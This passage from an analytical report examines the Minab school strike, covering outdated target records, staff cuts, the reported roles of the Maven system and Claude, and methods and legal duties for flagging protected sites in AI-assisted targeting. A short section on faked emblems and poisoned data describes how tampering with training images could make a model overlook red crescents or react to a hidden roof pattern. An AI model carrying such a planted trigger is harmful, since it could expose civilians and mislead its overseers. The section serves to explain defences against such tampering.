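In late 2022 Congress directed the Pentagon to set up the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office for reducing civilian harm. Part of its job was to help keep the no-strike lists current. Wes Bryant, who led the office's assessments of civilian harm, told the Associated Press that Hegseth cut the office sharply and that its work on the lists stopped. According to Erfan's account of a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation, the Pentagon cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and the team at Central Command went from ten people to one. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

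An anonymous former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the strike was a natural result of these cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. That is possible but hard to establish, because the error was already several years old when the office opened, and the office did not find it while fully staffed. Bryant said that the no-strike list was known to be out of date when he worked there.

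The cuts did remove people who might have acted on a warning. A team of ten whose job was to look for civilians might have followed up an alert about an old record for a site next to a town. Analysts whose job is to find more targets have little time to research the history of one building. Only one person was left on the civilian-harm team for the whole of Central Command's region, so even if a tool had correctly flagged the school, there would have been almost nobody on that team to receive the alert.

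### What staff expected of Maven

Bloomberg's investigation also found that some Central Command staff had expected the Maven Smart System to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site, according to Erfan. It raised no such flag. If the report is right, these staff may have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that the record was sound. Unless designers show users what the software has checked, users may be unable to tell whether a check found nothing or was never run.

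It isn't clear that Maven could flag outdated intelligence at the time. Palantir denies that it was responsible for finding deficiencies in the intelligence, though it has since added a feature for re-examining the intelligence behind a target. To flag old evidence, as staff expected, Maven would have needed the date of each piece and a rule for how old was too old. To warn that the building was a school, it would also have needed the 2019 note, a recent image or a public listing.

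Bloomberg's account is hard to reconcile with CNN's. CNN reported that there were alerts about old intelligence and that senior commanders bypassed them, while Bloomberg reported that staff waited for a flag that did not appear. Both could be true if the alerts were in the underlying database and Maven did not display them, or if commanders saw them and the staff below did not. But if the platform with the alerts was Maven, one of the accounts is wrong or incomplete. The software needs a better warning if Bloomberg is right, whereas CNN's account implies that commanders need a reason to heed the warning they already had.

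### Was AI to blame?

According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg has reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target. The Washington Post had earlier reported that Maven suggested targets for the campaign, ranked them by importance and gave their precise coordinates, but it did not link this to the school. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth to ask how much the Pentagon had used AI in its strikes.

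Officials have mostly blamed causes other than AI. Those who spoke to The New York Times said that investigators had looked at AI models and other software, but that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they attributed to a common human mistake. They said that Anthropic's Claude helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that the United States had been preparing targets for a war with Iran for decades, and that it would be surprising if this site had not already been on a list. Albergotti, whose sources are former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can take in far more information than human analysts.

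These claims conflict less than they seem to, because "recommended" could mean two things. An image-recognition model may have identified the building as military, which would be an error by the AI. Or Maven may have taken an existing entry from the target database, ranked it and put it on a list, in which case the mistake was in the data and the software repeated it. The second reading fits better with the old label and the 2019 note, but no public evidence rules out the first. David Petraeus, a retired general who once headed Central Command, has said he believes that a human made the final decision. Pentagon policy requires a human decision on every target, so his statement doesn't settle how the building came to be proposed as one.

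Arguably, the two causes should not be separated. According to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg's findings, old intelligence, staff cuts and reliance on AI under time pressure made one another worse. With Maven's help, staff did in minutes what used to take hours, so they had less time to notice an old label, and some expected the software to detect it. On this view, the wrong record became deadly only when a fast system turned thousands of such records into targets. The article's headline, that the Pentagon "blames AI", is stronger than its text, which lists AI as one of three failures.

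This argument is persuasive up to a point. As in Belgrade, old data can lead to the wrong building without any AI, and commanders in a hurry might have skipped the same checks with older software. Albergotti's point is also limited, because although Maven and Claude were both in use that day, nobody is known to have set them to check satellite images or business listings, whatever they could have found there. On the current evidence, the error most likely began with people and a neglected database, and AI made it easier to miss. Investigators could test this with Maven's logs, which should record whether the site came from the old database or a new detection, which alerts were on the screen, and who opened them.

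## How could a tool recognise a protected site, and how often would it be wrong?

A targeting tool can warn about a school only if it has some evidence that the school is there. At Minab the evidence was in satellite images, business listings and an analyst's note, and software would have needed a different method to find each. Developers have built or proposed five main methods: searching lists of known sites, comparing old and new images, recognising emblems, reading public documents, and looking for contradictions in the target's own file. Any of them can miss a protected site or raise a false alarm, but there is very little public evidence of how often this happens.

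### Searching lists around the target

Palantir's Collateral Concern Check searches for recorded civilian sites within a circle around a proposed target. The customer chooses the radius and the data sets, which always include the no-strike list. That list can be out of date. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Palantir therefore suggests adding newer sources, such as phone location data and recent photos or videos from social media and aid groups.

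The number of sites a search finds depends heavily on its radius, because the area of a circle grows with the square of the radius. If a city had five recorded sites per square kilometre (an invented figure), a search would find on average 0.16 sites within 100 metres, about 4 within 500 metres and about 16 within a kilometre. A wide search helps estimate damage to neighbouring sites, but checking whether the target itself is a clinic only requires searching within the building's outline. A hurried analyst may overlook a match for the target if it appears ninth in a list of 16 results, so designers should probably display it separately.

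A tool typically fails when nobody has recorded the site. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that the Minab school was less than 100 yards from the naval base. A search of even a small circle around the base would have covered the school, but it would have returned the school only if one of the chosen data sets listed it.

A list search is more promising when the military already has the information but people fail to use it. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) discusses the 2015 US attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and Saudi-led coalition attacks on hospitals in Yemen. These hospitals had reported their locations and were on no-strike lists. Most of the Yemen attacks were on targets that came up at short notice, when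 staff may not consult the list, and an automatic search takes seconds. However, the software checks only the coordinates it receives. If staff attach a report about an enemy post to the wrong building, or a crew attacks a different building from the one on the order, the search can return no match.

Better reporting of protected sites' locations would also help. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* (2023) describes notification systems that are incompatible, slow and full of duplicates. CNA, a non-profit research organisation that runs the US Navy's analysis centre, backed the Human Security Information System, a shared record in which aid groups could enter and update their own locations for militaries to import directly. The US aid agency USAID was developing it, but the government closed the agency in 2025 and the project's status is unclear.

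### Comparing old and new images

CNA's analysts studied more than 2,000 cases of civilian harm from 20 years of military operations and sorted the causes into 12 pathways. Based on this work, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, proposed four kinds of alert as starting points:

- people who have come near the target since planning began;
- differences between the image behind the damage estimate and a more recent one;
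- a tracked vehicle that surveillance has confused with another;
- a protective emblem that the operators have missed.

CNA argues that AI could at least partly address all 12 pathways. The case studies are good evidence of what goes wrong, but they can't show how well software would prevent it. Lewis and Ilachinski call their report a first step. They observed that no military seemed to be choosing equipment for how well it protects civilians.

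To compare two images, software first aligns them so that the same wall falls in the same place in both. It then allows for differences in light, season and camera angle, and marks what has changed. Another model or an analyst has to interpret the changes. In the example of the clinic beside an army depot, the software might mark a new gate onto the street and a row of parked cars.

To detect a change in a building's use, a tool has to start from an image taken when somebody last had good reason to call the building military. Lewis and Ilachinski's alert would instead compare the picture used for the damage estimate with one taken just before the attack. This could reveal extra vehicles outside a building, but it would probably have missed the school in Minab. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* cites Evan Hill, a Washington Post reporter, who found that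 the school's murals had been visible on Google Earth for at least eight years. Both pictures would have shown the murals, so the software would have found no change.

Even with the right pair of images, the method misses a clinic that moves into a warehouse without altering the outside. It also raises false alarms, because armies build fences, repaint walls and lay out football pitches on their bases. The former officials who told Albergotti that AI would be unlikely to make the Minab mistake may be right about that building, which had changed a lot. No public test shows how often software can tell a change of use from ordinary building work.

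### Recognising emblems

The red cross, red crescent and red crystal mark medical staff, vehicles and buildings that the law protects. Devitt and colleagues ran Faster R-CNN, an open-source object detector from the mid-2010s, on video of a mobile military hospital. The detector drew a box around each tent or truck and a smaller box around each red cross. A simple rule then counted a tent as carrying the emblem if the emblem's box was inside the tent's box.

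The few successes pictured show that the method can work, but not how often it fails. Lewis and Ilachinski report that Australian forces ran field experiments and found the function useful. Christine Boshuijzen-van Burken, a researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Riotact (2023) that Australian software could detect objects including the red cross and red crescent. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) explains that such software labels an object only if it is in the system's digital library. A system whose library lacks the red crystal will therefore miss that emblem, even if it can detect the red cross.

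Newer detectors are much better than Faster R-CNN, but they can't recognise an emblem that the camera doesn't capture. A thermal infrared camera records heat, so a red cross can look almost identical to its white background if the paint is all at the same temperature. CNA warns that crews are more likely to miss coloured emblems today because so many sensors rely on infrared. Software that receives the same images has the same problem. Darkness, dust and cloud can also hide an emblem from an ordinary camera.

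*A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2023) proposes adding signals that other sensors can pick up. A hospital would transmit a radar signal, and an approaching weapon would use it to calculate the hospital's position and check that position against a database of protected sites. The weapon would then send a radio query, which an electronic tag at the hospital would answer. The proposal is mainly meant for weapons that could abort an attack, but a planning tool could use the same database and record any signals that drones had picked up. The system would be expensive because every hospital would need working transmitters, and older weapons would need new sensors or have to be retired. Walls and other radio traffic can block the tags' signals, and a field clinic may be unwilling to broadcast its position to an enemy it doesn't trust.

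Even a perfect emblem detector would cover only some protected sites. Schools don't normally carry a red cross, so the lack of an emblem is almost no evidence that a building is military. Aid organisations often use their own logos, which the software would need separate training to recognise. These organisations also travel in convoys, use armoured vehicles and keep supplies in guarded compounds, all of which a model trained to find threats can misclassify as military.

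### Testing emblem recognition before use

*A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, a Just Security article written after the Minab strike, says the Pentagon has no specific requirement that targeting algorithms recognise aid workers or protective emblems. It suggests that emblems are either missing from the training data of military models or treated as background. This is plausible, since much battlefield footage shows combat, but outsiders can't check it because the training data are not public.

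The article proposes that the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation run pass/fail tests before a system is used. An algorithm would pass only if it did not recommend a strike when an emblem was present. The commander responsible for a region would also have to confirm that the system had been validated for the aid groups and civilian conditions there. The International Committee of the Red Cross could set up a working group on training data and common standards.

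This would be clearly better than no test, and fairly cheap, but its value would depend heavily on the number and variety of the test images. If an algorithm recognises the emblem in all 100 images of a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 images with no misses. The testers would need a separate set of images for each difficult condition, such as infrared at night or a dusty roof seen at an angle.

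The test also needs to include lawful targets, because otherwise an algorithm could pass by never recommending a strike. Withholding a recommendation goes further than flagging a site, so the Pentagon would have to decide what should happen when a hospital that displays an emblem has lost its protection.

### Faked emblems and poisoned data

An enemy could paint a red cross on the roof of an ammunition store. The law forbids this, but Lewis and Ilachinski accept that it will sometimes happen, and conclude that an emblem does not prove a site is protected. They still want the alert as a backup for when operators miss a genuine emblem. Just Security adds that an enemy's misuse of emblems does not remove the duty to protect civilians.

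How much an enemy gains from a fake emblem depends on what the tool does when it detects one. If the tool only flags the site, an analyst spends some time checking and the strike can still go ahead. If the tool refuses to proceed, a painted emblem may protect a military depot for as long as the software stays in use. Designers who want the tool to object more strongly therefore need better evidence than an emblem alone, such as an emblem on a building that the health ministry also lists as a medical facility.

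Poisoned data are harder to notice. Someone who can tamper with the training images might teach a model to overlook red crescents, or to detect a clinic wherever a certain pattern appears on a roof. An analyst can investigate a false alarm about a clinic, but when the model misses a red crescent, nobody sees anything unusual.

Devitt and colleagues propose that developers protect training data and labels from tampering, hand over all the data with the finished system, and make sure that others can rebuild the system from it. They also propose that developers never start from a model already trained on unverified data. This last rule would be hard to follow now, because large language models and many of the best image models are first trained on huge collections of web material that nobody has checked item by item. An armed force that wanted to use these models would have to rely on testing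 instead, and a test can easily miss a weakness that appears only when the input contains one particular pattern.

### Reading news, maps and aid reports

Palantir has demonstrated AI tools in its Target Workbench that scan unstructured material, such as reports, photos and videos, for signs of civilians. Air & Space Forces Magazine saw a demonstration in June 2025.

For a language model to find the clinic in a charity's annual report, several steps have to succeed:

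1. The system finds the report, perhaps in another language.
2. It extracts the clinic's name and address.
3. It matches the address to the target's coordinates.
4. It works out whether the clinic was still open at a recent date.
5. It shows the analyst the original passage.

Mistakes are likely in the third step. Two villages may share a name, a Persian street name can have several English spellings, and a report may give only the nearest town. A wrong match can wrongly locate the clinic at a real ammunition store, causing a false alarm, or away from the target, causing a miss. The fifth step is the best protection against invented reasons, because the analyst can compare the model's claim with the text.

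The Decoder reports that some targeting experts suggest a simpler method that needs no language model: automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps and marking anomalies for a person to review. This would probably have worked at Minab, where the school had a "years-long online presence", according to Just Security. It would work much less well for a clinic that opened in a basement last week, or in a region where the internet is down.

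Public sources can also be wrong or dishonest. Ten posts about a school may all repeat one rumour, and an enemy can post false reports to protect a missile site. Devitt and colleagues describe a system called TIDY that was designed for this problem. It gives less weight to sources with a poor record and groups similar sources so that repeated claims don't count as independent evidence. It then compares its estimates with what later proves true and adjusts the weight it gives each group. In a war, though, analysts may never learn the truth about many buildings, so TIDY would have few confirmed results to compare its estimates with.

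No public test measures how often a language model correctly identifies protected sites among real targets. General reading tests are weak evidence of this ability, because the difficult part is matching an incomplete record to a particular building.

### Looking for contradictions in the file

Upgrades made after the Minab strike let Maven re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies in it. The Yeshiva World, relaying Bloomberg's reporting in September 2026, also reports that the military now uses more public information in targeting and has strengthened the rules for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

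There is no public account of how the new functions work. In principle, a contradiction search breaks the file into separate claims, each with a source and a date, and compares them. For the clinic, it might find "ammunition store" in a record from ten years ago, "no military vehicles seen" in a recent image report, and "outpatient clinic" in last year's health ministry list. The software then displays the conflict without having to determine which claim is true.

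This method fails when the file is consistently wrong. Over ten years, one mistaken record can spread into a dozen later documents that all agree. At Minab, the note that contradicted the record was in another tool, so a search of the target's file alone would probably have missed it. Adding public information is therefore at least as important as the search. False alarms are also likely, because long intelligence files contain many harmless differences in dates, spellings and names for the same building.

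Warnings about out-of-date intelligence are simpler and older. Palantir's 2023 brochure for Target Workbench advertised alerts for the "decay time of intelligence", meaning how quickly information goes out of date. The brochure doesn't show that Central Command had switched on such alerts in February 2026, but it makes a technical limit a less likely explanation for the missing Maven warning that Bloomberg reported.

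Maven cannot correct the official databases, so even a successful warning may protect a site only temporarily. If Maven flags the clinic and an analyst drops the target, the master record will still list the building as an ammunition store. Unless somebody changes that record, the next search for ammunition stores will return the building. Another headquarters using different software would get no warning.

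If software could edit the master record directly, a bad match or a false report could relabel a real depot as a clinic for every user at once. It would be safer for Maven to send a correction request, with the evidence attached, to the office responsible for the entry. Some defence officials and outside experts told Bloomberg that outdated intelligence could still cause deadly mistakes despite the changes. No accuracy figures for the new functions are public.

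### What anyone has measured

The best-known public figures measure how well Maven identifies objects in general. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent.

These figures are at least two years old, and image recognition has improved a great deal since then, so they shouldn't be read as Maven's accuracy today. They also measure how well it picks out objects in images, which is easier than working out what happens inside a building. The drop in poor conditions still matters because smoke, dust and darkness are common in war and also hide emblems.

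A single accuracy figure can also mislead when protected sites are rare. If 20 of 1,000 targets are protected, a tool that never gives a warning is 98 per cent accurate but misses all 20. Buyers instead need to know what share of protected sites the tool catches and what share of lawful targets it wrongly flags.

An armed force could measure both by running the tool on old files for targets whose true status is now known, giving it only the information available before each strike. The cases CNA studied, along with a large sample of lawful targets, would be a good start. Minab would be a poor test for a recent language model, because the model may have learned from news reports that the building was a school.

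### How many warnings would be right?

In an invented example, a headquarters has 1,000 targets, of which 20 are protected sites and 980 are lawful. The tool catches 90 per cent of the protected sites and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the lawful targets.

- Correct warnings: 90 per cent of 20 = 18
- Misses: 20 − 18 = 2
- False alarms: 5 per cent of 980 = 49
- Share of warnings that are right: 18 ÷ (18 + 49) = about 27 per cent

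So nearly three out of four warnings are wrong, even though the tool flags only one lawful target in 20, because there are 49 times as many lawful targets as protected sites. A warning still gives the analyst a lot of information, since it raises the chance that a target is protected from 2 per cent to 27 per cent. But an analyst who has just dismissed three warnings in a row may underestimate how informative the next one is.

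Most detection software gives each target a score and warns if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more protected sites but also causes more false alarms. The rates in this table are also invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Threshold | Protected sites caught | Lawful targets flagged | Correct warnings | Misses | False alarms | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
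| High | 60% | 1% | 12 | 8 | 10 | 55% |
| Medium | 90% | 5% | 18 | 2 | 49 | 27% |
| Low | 95% | 15% | 19 | 1 | 147 | 11% |
| Very low | 100% | 40% | 20 | 0 | 392 | 5% |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium finds six more protected sites for 39 more false alarms, which seems worthwhile if one of the six is a school full of children. Lowering it again, from medium to low, finds one more site for 98 more false alarms. If an analyst needs half an hour to check each warning, this second change raises the workload from about 34 hours to 83. That may be acceptable in the months before a war. During a campaign that strikes 1,000 targets in a day, the checks would require a large team, and a tool that held every flagged target would delay 147 lawful strikes.

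The results also depend on how many protected sites are on the list. If better vetting had already cut the 20 to 10, the medium threshold would give 9 correct warnings and about 50 false alarms, so only 15 per cent of warnings would be right. The tool would seem to have got worse, although its error rates had not changed. If a neglected database left 100 protected sites among the 1,000 targets, 67 per cent of warnings would be right, but the tool would miss 10 sites. The number of protected sites on any real target list is not public, and the armed forces may not know it either.

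Combining two methods can reduce false alarms. Suppose an image comparison and a document search each catch 90 per cent of protected sites and wrongly flag 5 per cent of lawful targets, and their mistakes are unrelated. A tool that warned only when both methods flagged a target would give about 16 correct warnings, 4 misses and 2 false alarms. If it warned when either method flagged a target, it would catch nearly all 20 protected sites but raise about 96 false alarms. A practical tool could show every warning but put the targets that both methods flagged at the top of the queue.

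In practice, the mistakes are often related. A clinic may be too new to appear in either the latest satellite image or the latest aid report, and two databases may have copied the same old entry. A second method therefore usually helps less than this calculation suggests, and how much it helps depends on whether it uses evidence the first one lacked.

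## Does the law of armed conflict require such warnings?

No treaty requires targeting software to warn anyone about a protected site. The closest rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions that about 175 states have joined. They apply to the people who plan, approve and carry out attacks. The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties, according to the Irish Centre for Human Rights' *Education under attack during conflict* (2026). The remaining questions are what the rules require of people whose software could warn them, and which rules bind states that never joined.

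### Doubt, care and verification

Under Article 52(3), if it is doubtful whether a school, a house or another object "normally dedicated to civilian purposes" is being used to contribute to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. The law professors Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, writing in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a series on the US Military Academy law blog Articles of War, point out that this rule leaves out objects without a settled civilian purpose, such as transport and communication facilities. The rule also covers only doubt about present use, so the presumption does not apply if an attacker considers a building a military objective because of its location or the enemy's plans for it.

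For old records, the most important limit of Article 52(3) is that it applies only if somebody has a doubt. In the example of the clinic that an old record lists as an ammunition store, no one on the staff knows there is a clinic, so no one asks whether the enemy is misusing it. The rule does not protect the patients until an image, a report or a flag raises a doubt.

Article 57(1) requires attackers to take "constant care" to spare civilians and civilian objects throughout military operations. It prescribes no particular step, so it is hard to say when someone has broken it. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, treats constant care as a continuous duty that covers planning as well as the moment of approval. That would include the use of target records that staff know to be old. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural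 Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, relay the account of a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who appeared in a Sky documentary. According to the analyst, internal rules called for a fresh review of developed targets every three to five years, but leaders accepted a much slower pace. Some of that neglect happened in peacetime, when it is less clear that the duty applies, but the duty certainly applied to anyone who used the records to plan a wartime attack.

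The most relevant rule is Article 57(2)(a)(i), which requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and has no special protection. Unlike the presumption, this duty applies even when there is no doubt, so an officer who feels sure that a building is an ammunition store still has to check. Lawyers generally take "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, considering both humanitarian and military needs. Just Security argues that the duty requires, at a minimum, reasonably current data. On that view, it is hard to justify using a record of a fixed building that is years out of date when public satellite images showed that the building's use had changed.

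Article 57(2)(b) applies once an attack is under way or about to start. Attackers must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection. "Apparent" is a higher standard than "doubtful". A flag that came with live video of patients at the door would probably meet it. A flag that said only "possible medical site" would not, though it would be a good reason to look again while there was time. The rule also works only if the warning reaches someone who can still stop the weapon. Just Security counts three missile strikes on the school compound and asks whether anyone reassessed the target between them.

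### Does the software itself need a legal review?

Article 36 applies much earlier, when a state develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must then determine whether international law would prohibit using it in some or all circumstances. Lawyers disagree about whether a decision support system counts as a weapon, means or method of warfare. It injures nobody by itself, and a definition wide enough to include it might also include maps and spreadsheets. But software that proposes buildings for attack can affect who dies more than the choice of bomb does.

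Natali Gbele, a doctoral researcher in Munich, avoids this dispute in *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) by relying on Article 57. She argues that if staff use AI to help verify targets, the duty to verify extends to the AI, and commanders must assess whether it is reliable. This seems right in principle, but a commander can't test an image recogniser during a campaign, so somebody has to do it beforehand. Bill Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, offers a partial answer in his commentary for the same Articles of War series. Writing about automated responses to very fast threats, he takes the provisional view that the duty to act in good faith also covers the people who buy, test, install and monitor such systems.

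Even a full review under Article 36 would not guarantee a warning function. Reviewers ask whether using the tool would be unlawful, and an armed force can lawfully use a tool that never warns if its staff check the targets another way. Reviewers could still measure how often the tool nominates protected sites as targets, including sites that display an emblem, and approve it only if a separate check follows.

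### The warning owed to a hospital

An older and stricter rule protects hospitals, and it binds every state because all are parties to the 1949 Geneva Conventions. Under Article 19 of the Fourth Convention, a civilian hospital loses its protection only if someone uses it to commit "acts harmful to the enemy" outside its humanitarian duties. Treating wounded soldiers is not such an act, nor is storing small arms taken from them. Even after a harmful act, the protection ends only when the attacker has given a warning, with a reasonable deadline where appropriate, and the hospital has ignored it. Article 13 of the Protocol has a similar rule for other civilian medical units, which can include a clinic recognised by the authorities.

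This warning goes to the other side, while a tool's flag goes to the attacker's own staff. But without the flag, staff may think they are attacking an ammunition store and fail to give the warning because they don't know they owe one.

"Possible hospital" is therefore a better flag than "possible protected site," because the type of site determines what the analyst has to check. For a school, the analyst has to find out whether it is in military use today. For a hospital, the analyst also has to find out whether that use amounts to a harmful act, whether anybody has warned the hospital, and whether the deadline has passed. A tool that contests a hospital target could prompt the analyst for the date of the warning.

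### States outside the Protocol

A state that has not joined a treaty may still be bound by the same rule as customary international law. Custom forms when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. The rules differ a good deal here:

| Rule | Does it bind states outside the Protocol? |
|---|---|
| Presumption of civilian use, Article 52(3) | Disputed; the Pentagon accepts its own version |
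| Constant care, Article 57(1) | Yes, by the usual view |
| Everything feasible to verify, Article 57(2)(a)(i) | Yes, by the usual view |
| Cancel or suspend, Article 57(2)(b) | Yes, by the usual view |
| Review of new weapons, Article 36 | Disputed; the United States reviews weapons under its own rules |
| Warning before a hospital loses protection | Yes, under the 1949 Conventions |

The presumption is the least settled of the rules on attacks. Nasu and Watts note that even the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) does not list it as a rule in its study of customary law, though it expresses sympathy for the presumption in the commentary.

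The Pentagon's Law of War Manual, the guide for US military lawyers and commanders, used to deny that there was any presumption of protected status. The Pentagon worried that a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows, and that enemies might exploit it by mixing with civilians. It reversed its position in July 2023. *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), a note from the American Society of International Law, gives the new text. Commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Just Security was still citing this passage after the Minab strike.

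Commanders may nevertheless attack "even if they have some doubt", but they must decide in good faith on the information available, take feasible precautions to verify the target, and meet their other duties to reduce harm to civilians. No fixed standard of evidence applies, but speculation is not enough to justify an attack.

The US presumption starts earlier than the Protocol's, since it covers every object and doesn't depend on doubt. Nasu and Watts object that it goes further than the Protocol's members have agreed to go. The US presumption is also easier to overcome. In practice, the gap between the United States and its allies may be small, because some allies read the Protocol narrowly. The United Kingdom applies the Protocol's presumption only where there is "substantial doubt", and Norway's manual calls for weighing the doubt against the importance of the attack.

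The revised Manual's examples of feasible precautions also include checking targets against no-strike lists, gathering more information, and reviewing previously approved targets at reasonable intervals. A tool that matches coordinates to a no-strike list, or flags an old record, does part of this work. These examples don't make such a tool compulsory, though, and the Manual adds that none of these requirements prevents commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance". Two members of Congress, Sara Jacobs and Richard Durbin, have criticised the Manual for requiring "feasible precautions" rather than "all feasible precautions".

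### Precautions before the operator sees the target

Most legal writing about AI and verification concentrates on the person at the screen: how much time the operator has, what training, and how much trust in the machine. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, argues that the duty to verify covers every stage of using an AI tool, and that some of the necessary precautions lie outside the human operator. He divides the process roughly as follows, here with buildings as the example:

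1. **Legal qualification.** People decide which kinds of object are lawful targets, such as the enemy's ammunition stores.
2. **Choice of method.** They decide how to sort individual buildings into targets and non-targets, by hand or with the help of AI.
3. **Choice of features.** They decide what evidence will mark a building as an ammunition store, perhaps guard posts, trucks or a code in a database.
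4. **Classification.** The software applies those features, and an operator confirms or rejects the result.
5. **Identification and location.** The staff match the target on the list to a particular building on the ground, which again involves choosing a method and features.

Wolf reasons that an error at any stage can get civilians killed, so a duty that covered only some stages would not protect them. Suppose lawyers carefully gather evidence that one factory is a military objective, but the pilots fly so high for their own safety that they can't distinguish it from civilian factories nearby. If the duty ended with the lawyers' decision, the pilots could carelessly attack the wrong factory without breaking the law.

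He also cites the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia as saying that a commander must set up an effective intelligence system and direct forces to "use available technical means to properly identify targets". The quote comes from a committee that advised the tribunal's prosecutor on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign, so it carries less authority than a judgment. Still, it is probably the closest thing in the case materials to a rule about using available technology.

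Wolf's main example is Lavender, a system that Israel reportedly used to rate residents of Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. The reporting is disputed, and Wolf does not assume that it is accurate. As described, Lavender relied on proxies, which are signs, such as changing phones every few months, that tend to accompany membership of an armed group but do not themselves make anyone a lawful target. Similarly, a depot is a lawful target only if it has a military role now, and guard posts and trucks are just proxies for that role. A ten-year-old database code is also a proxy, and it becomes less reliable each year that nobody checks it.

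Several of Wolf's precautions concern the choice and testing of proxies. Before using a tool, an armed force can measure how often the tool makes wrongful nominations. The force can also choose better features, allow more computing time, obtain sharper images or demand a closer match. Demanding a closer match, however, can exclude real targets. In one of Wolf's examples, 99 per cent of those who show every sign are real targets, but only half of the real targets show every sign, so requiring a full match would miss the other half.

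A headquarters could bar the software from nominating a building based on a record more than five years old, unless a recent image supported it. That precaution would take effect before any operator saw the target. A flag is a mixed case, because designers build it into the tool but it protects nobody until a person acts on it. It resembles what Wolf calls an additional classification feature, a test that the software did not use to nominate the target and that a person applies afterward. He expects such tests to help most when the tool makes many mistakes, but always to take time and rule out some lawful targets.

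### A flag that costs 30 minutes

How much of this the law requires depends on what counts as "feasible". By Wolf's test, a precaution is feasible when its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military disadvantages. The benefit is the number of civilians it saves from death or injury. The disadvantages can include delay, staff time, danger to the attacker's troops and targets that escape. Armed forces can weigh these when deciding how much effort to put into checking a target, but not when applying the ban on attacking civilians.

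Whether a measure passes the test can depend on how often the tool is wrong. If 20 in every 100 nominations are wrong, halving the error rate prevents 10 wrong nominations per 100. If only 1 in 100 is wrong, halving the rate prevents 1 per 200, and a burdensome measure may no longer be worth it.

Under this test, displaying a flag is nearly always feasible because it takes no noticeable time. Investigating the flag takes an analyst half an hour. In the earlier example of 1,000 targets, checking all 67 flags takes about 34 hours, or a little under two hours for each of the 18 protected sites found. If the staff have weeks to prepare, it is hard to see what military disadvantage could outweigh the benefit of finding those sites.

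About 27 per cent of the flags are right, so if a clinic would have 20 people inside, attacking one flagged building would put an average of 0.27 × 20 = 5.4 civilians at risk. A half-hour check could spare them if the analyst identifies the building correctly and the staff act on the finding. If the building is listed as a depot in next week's plan, the check would have almost no effect on the operation. On the first night of a campaign, with aircraft an hour away, there is still time for the check, and the crew could be given another target if it ran late. But if a rocket launcher beside the building is about to fire on a town in ten minutes, half an hour is too long. The duty still applies, though. A two-minute look at drone video may be feasible, and if it is, the attacker must take it.

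Wolf's test offers no common unit for comparing five lives with a lost depot. It also depends on Wolf's inference that either humanitarian or military needs must outweigh the other, while the accepted definition of feasibility only requires decision-makers to consider both. Another lawyer might read "everything feasible" more strictly, as requiring attackers to take any precaution that still leaves the mission possible.

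The other weakness is that attackers partly create their own time pressure. Half an hour is hard to spare if a headquarters has scheduled 1,000 strikes for one day and assigned four analysts to check them. Woodcock and Dorsey warn that fast AI-assisted operations may gradually lower what lawyers accept as feasible or reasonable. One possible reply, based on Wolf's stages, is that planners also choose the size of the target list and the number of analysts. A lawyer can therefore ask whether more time was feasible when they made those choices, as well as on the night of the strike.

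### Does an available warning become a required one?

If targeting software can flag possible protected sites and a headquarters leaves that function off, has the headquarters failed to do everything feasible?

Boothby makes the best argument that the law requires such warnings, although he was discussing a different problem. The US Manual treats training and red-teaming, in which colleagues deliberately challenge a plan, as optional ways to reduce errors of judgement. Boothby replies that if an armed force knows that such errors lead to misidentified targets and that certain practices reduce them, using those practices is surely part of its legal duty. The same reasoning applies when the errors come from old data and a tested warning function reduces them. The function takes few resources to use once it exists, and its sole purpose is verification. The information needed to identify a protected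 site is often public as well. Gbele draws on the legal scholar Marko Milanovic's point that journalists established from open sources that the building in Minab was a school, so military staff could probably have done so too.

In *Deciding under algorithms*, a 2026 guest post on the ICRC's blog, the legal researcher Yéelen Marie Geairon argues that AI tools create no new obligations but raise the diligence that existing ones demand. The post does not state the ICRC's own position. Geairon writes about civilian infrastructure, such as an electrical substation that may supply an army base as well as homes, hospitals and water pumps. Without a model of the grid, planners can foresee a blackout only in general terms. Software can estimate how long it would last, which districts would lose power and how hospitals would be affected. Planners who have that estimate must consider it when they weigh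 the expected harm against the military advantage.

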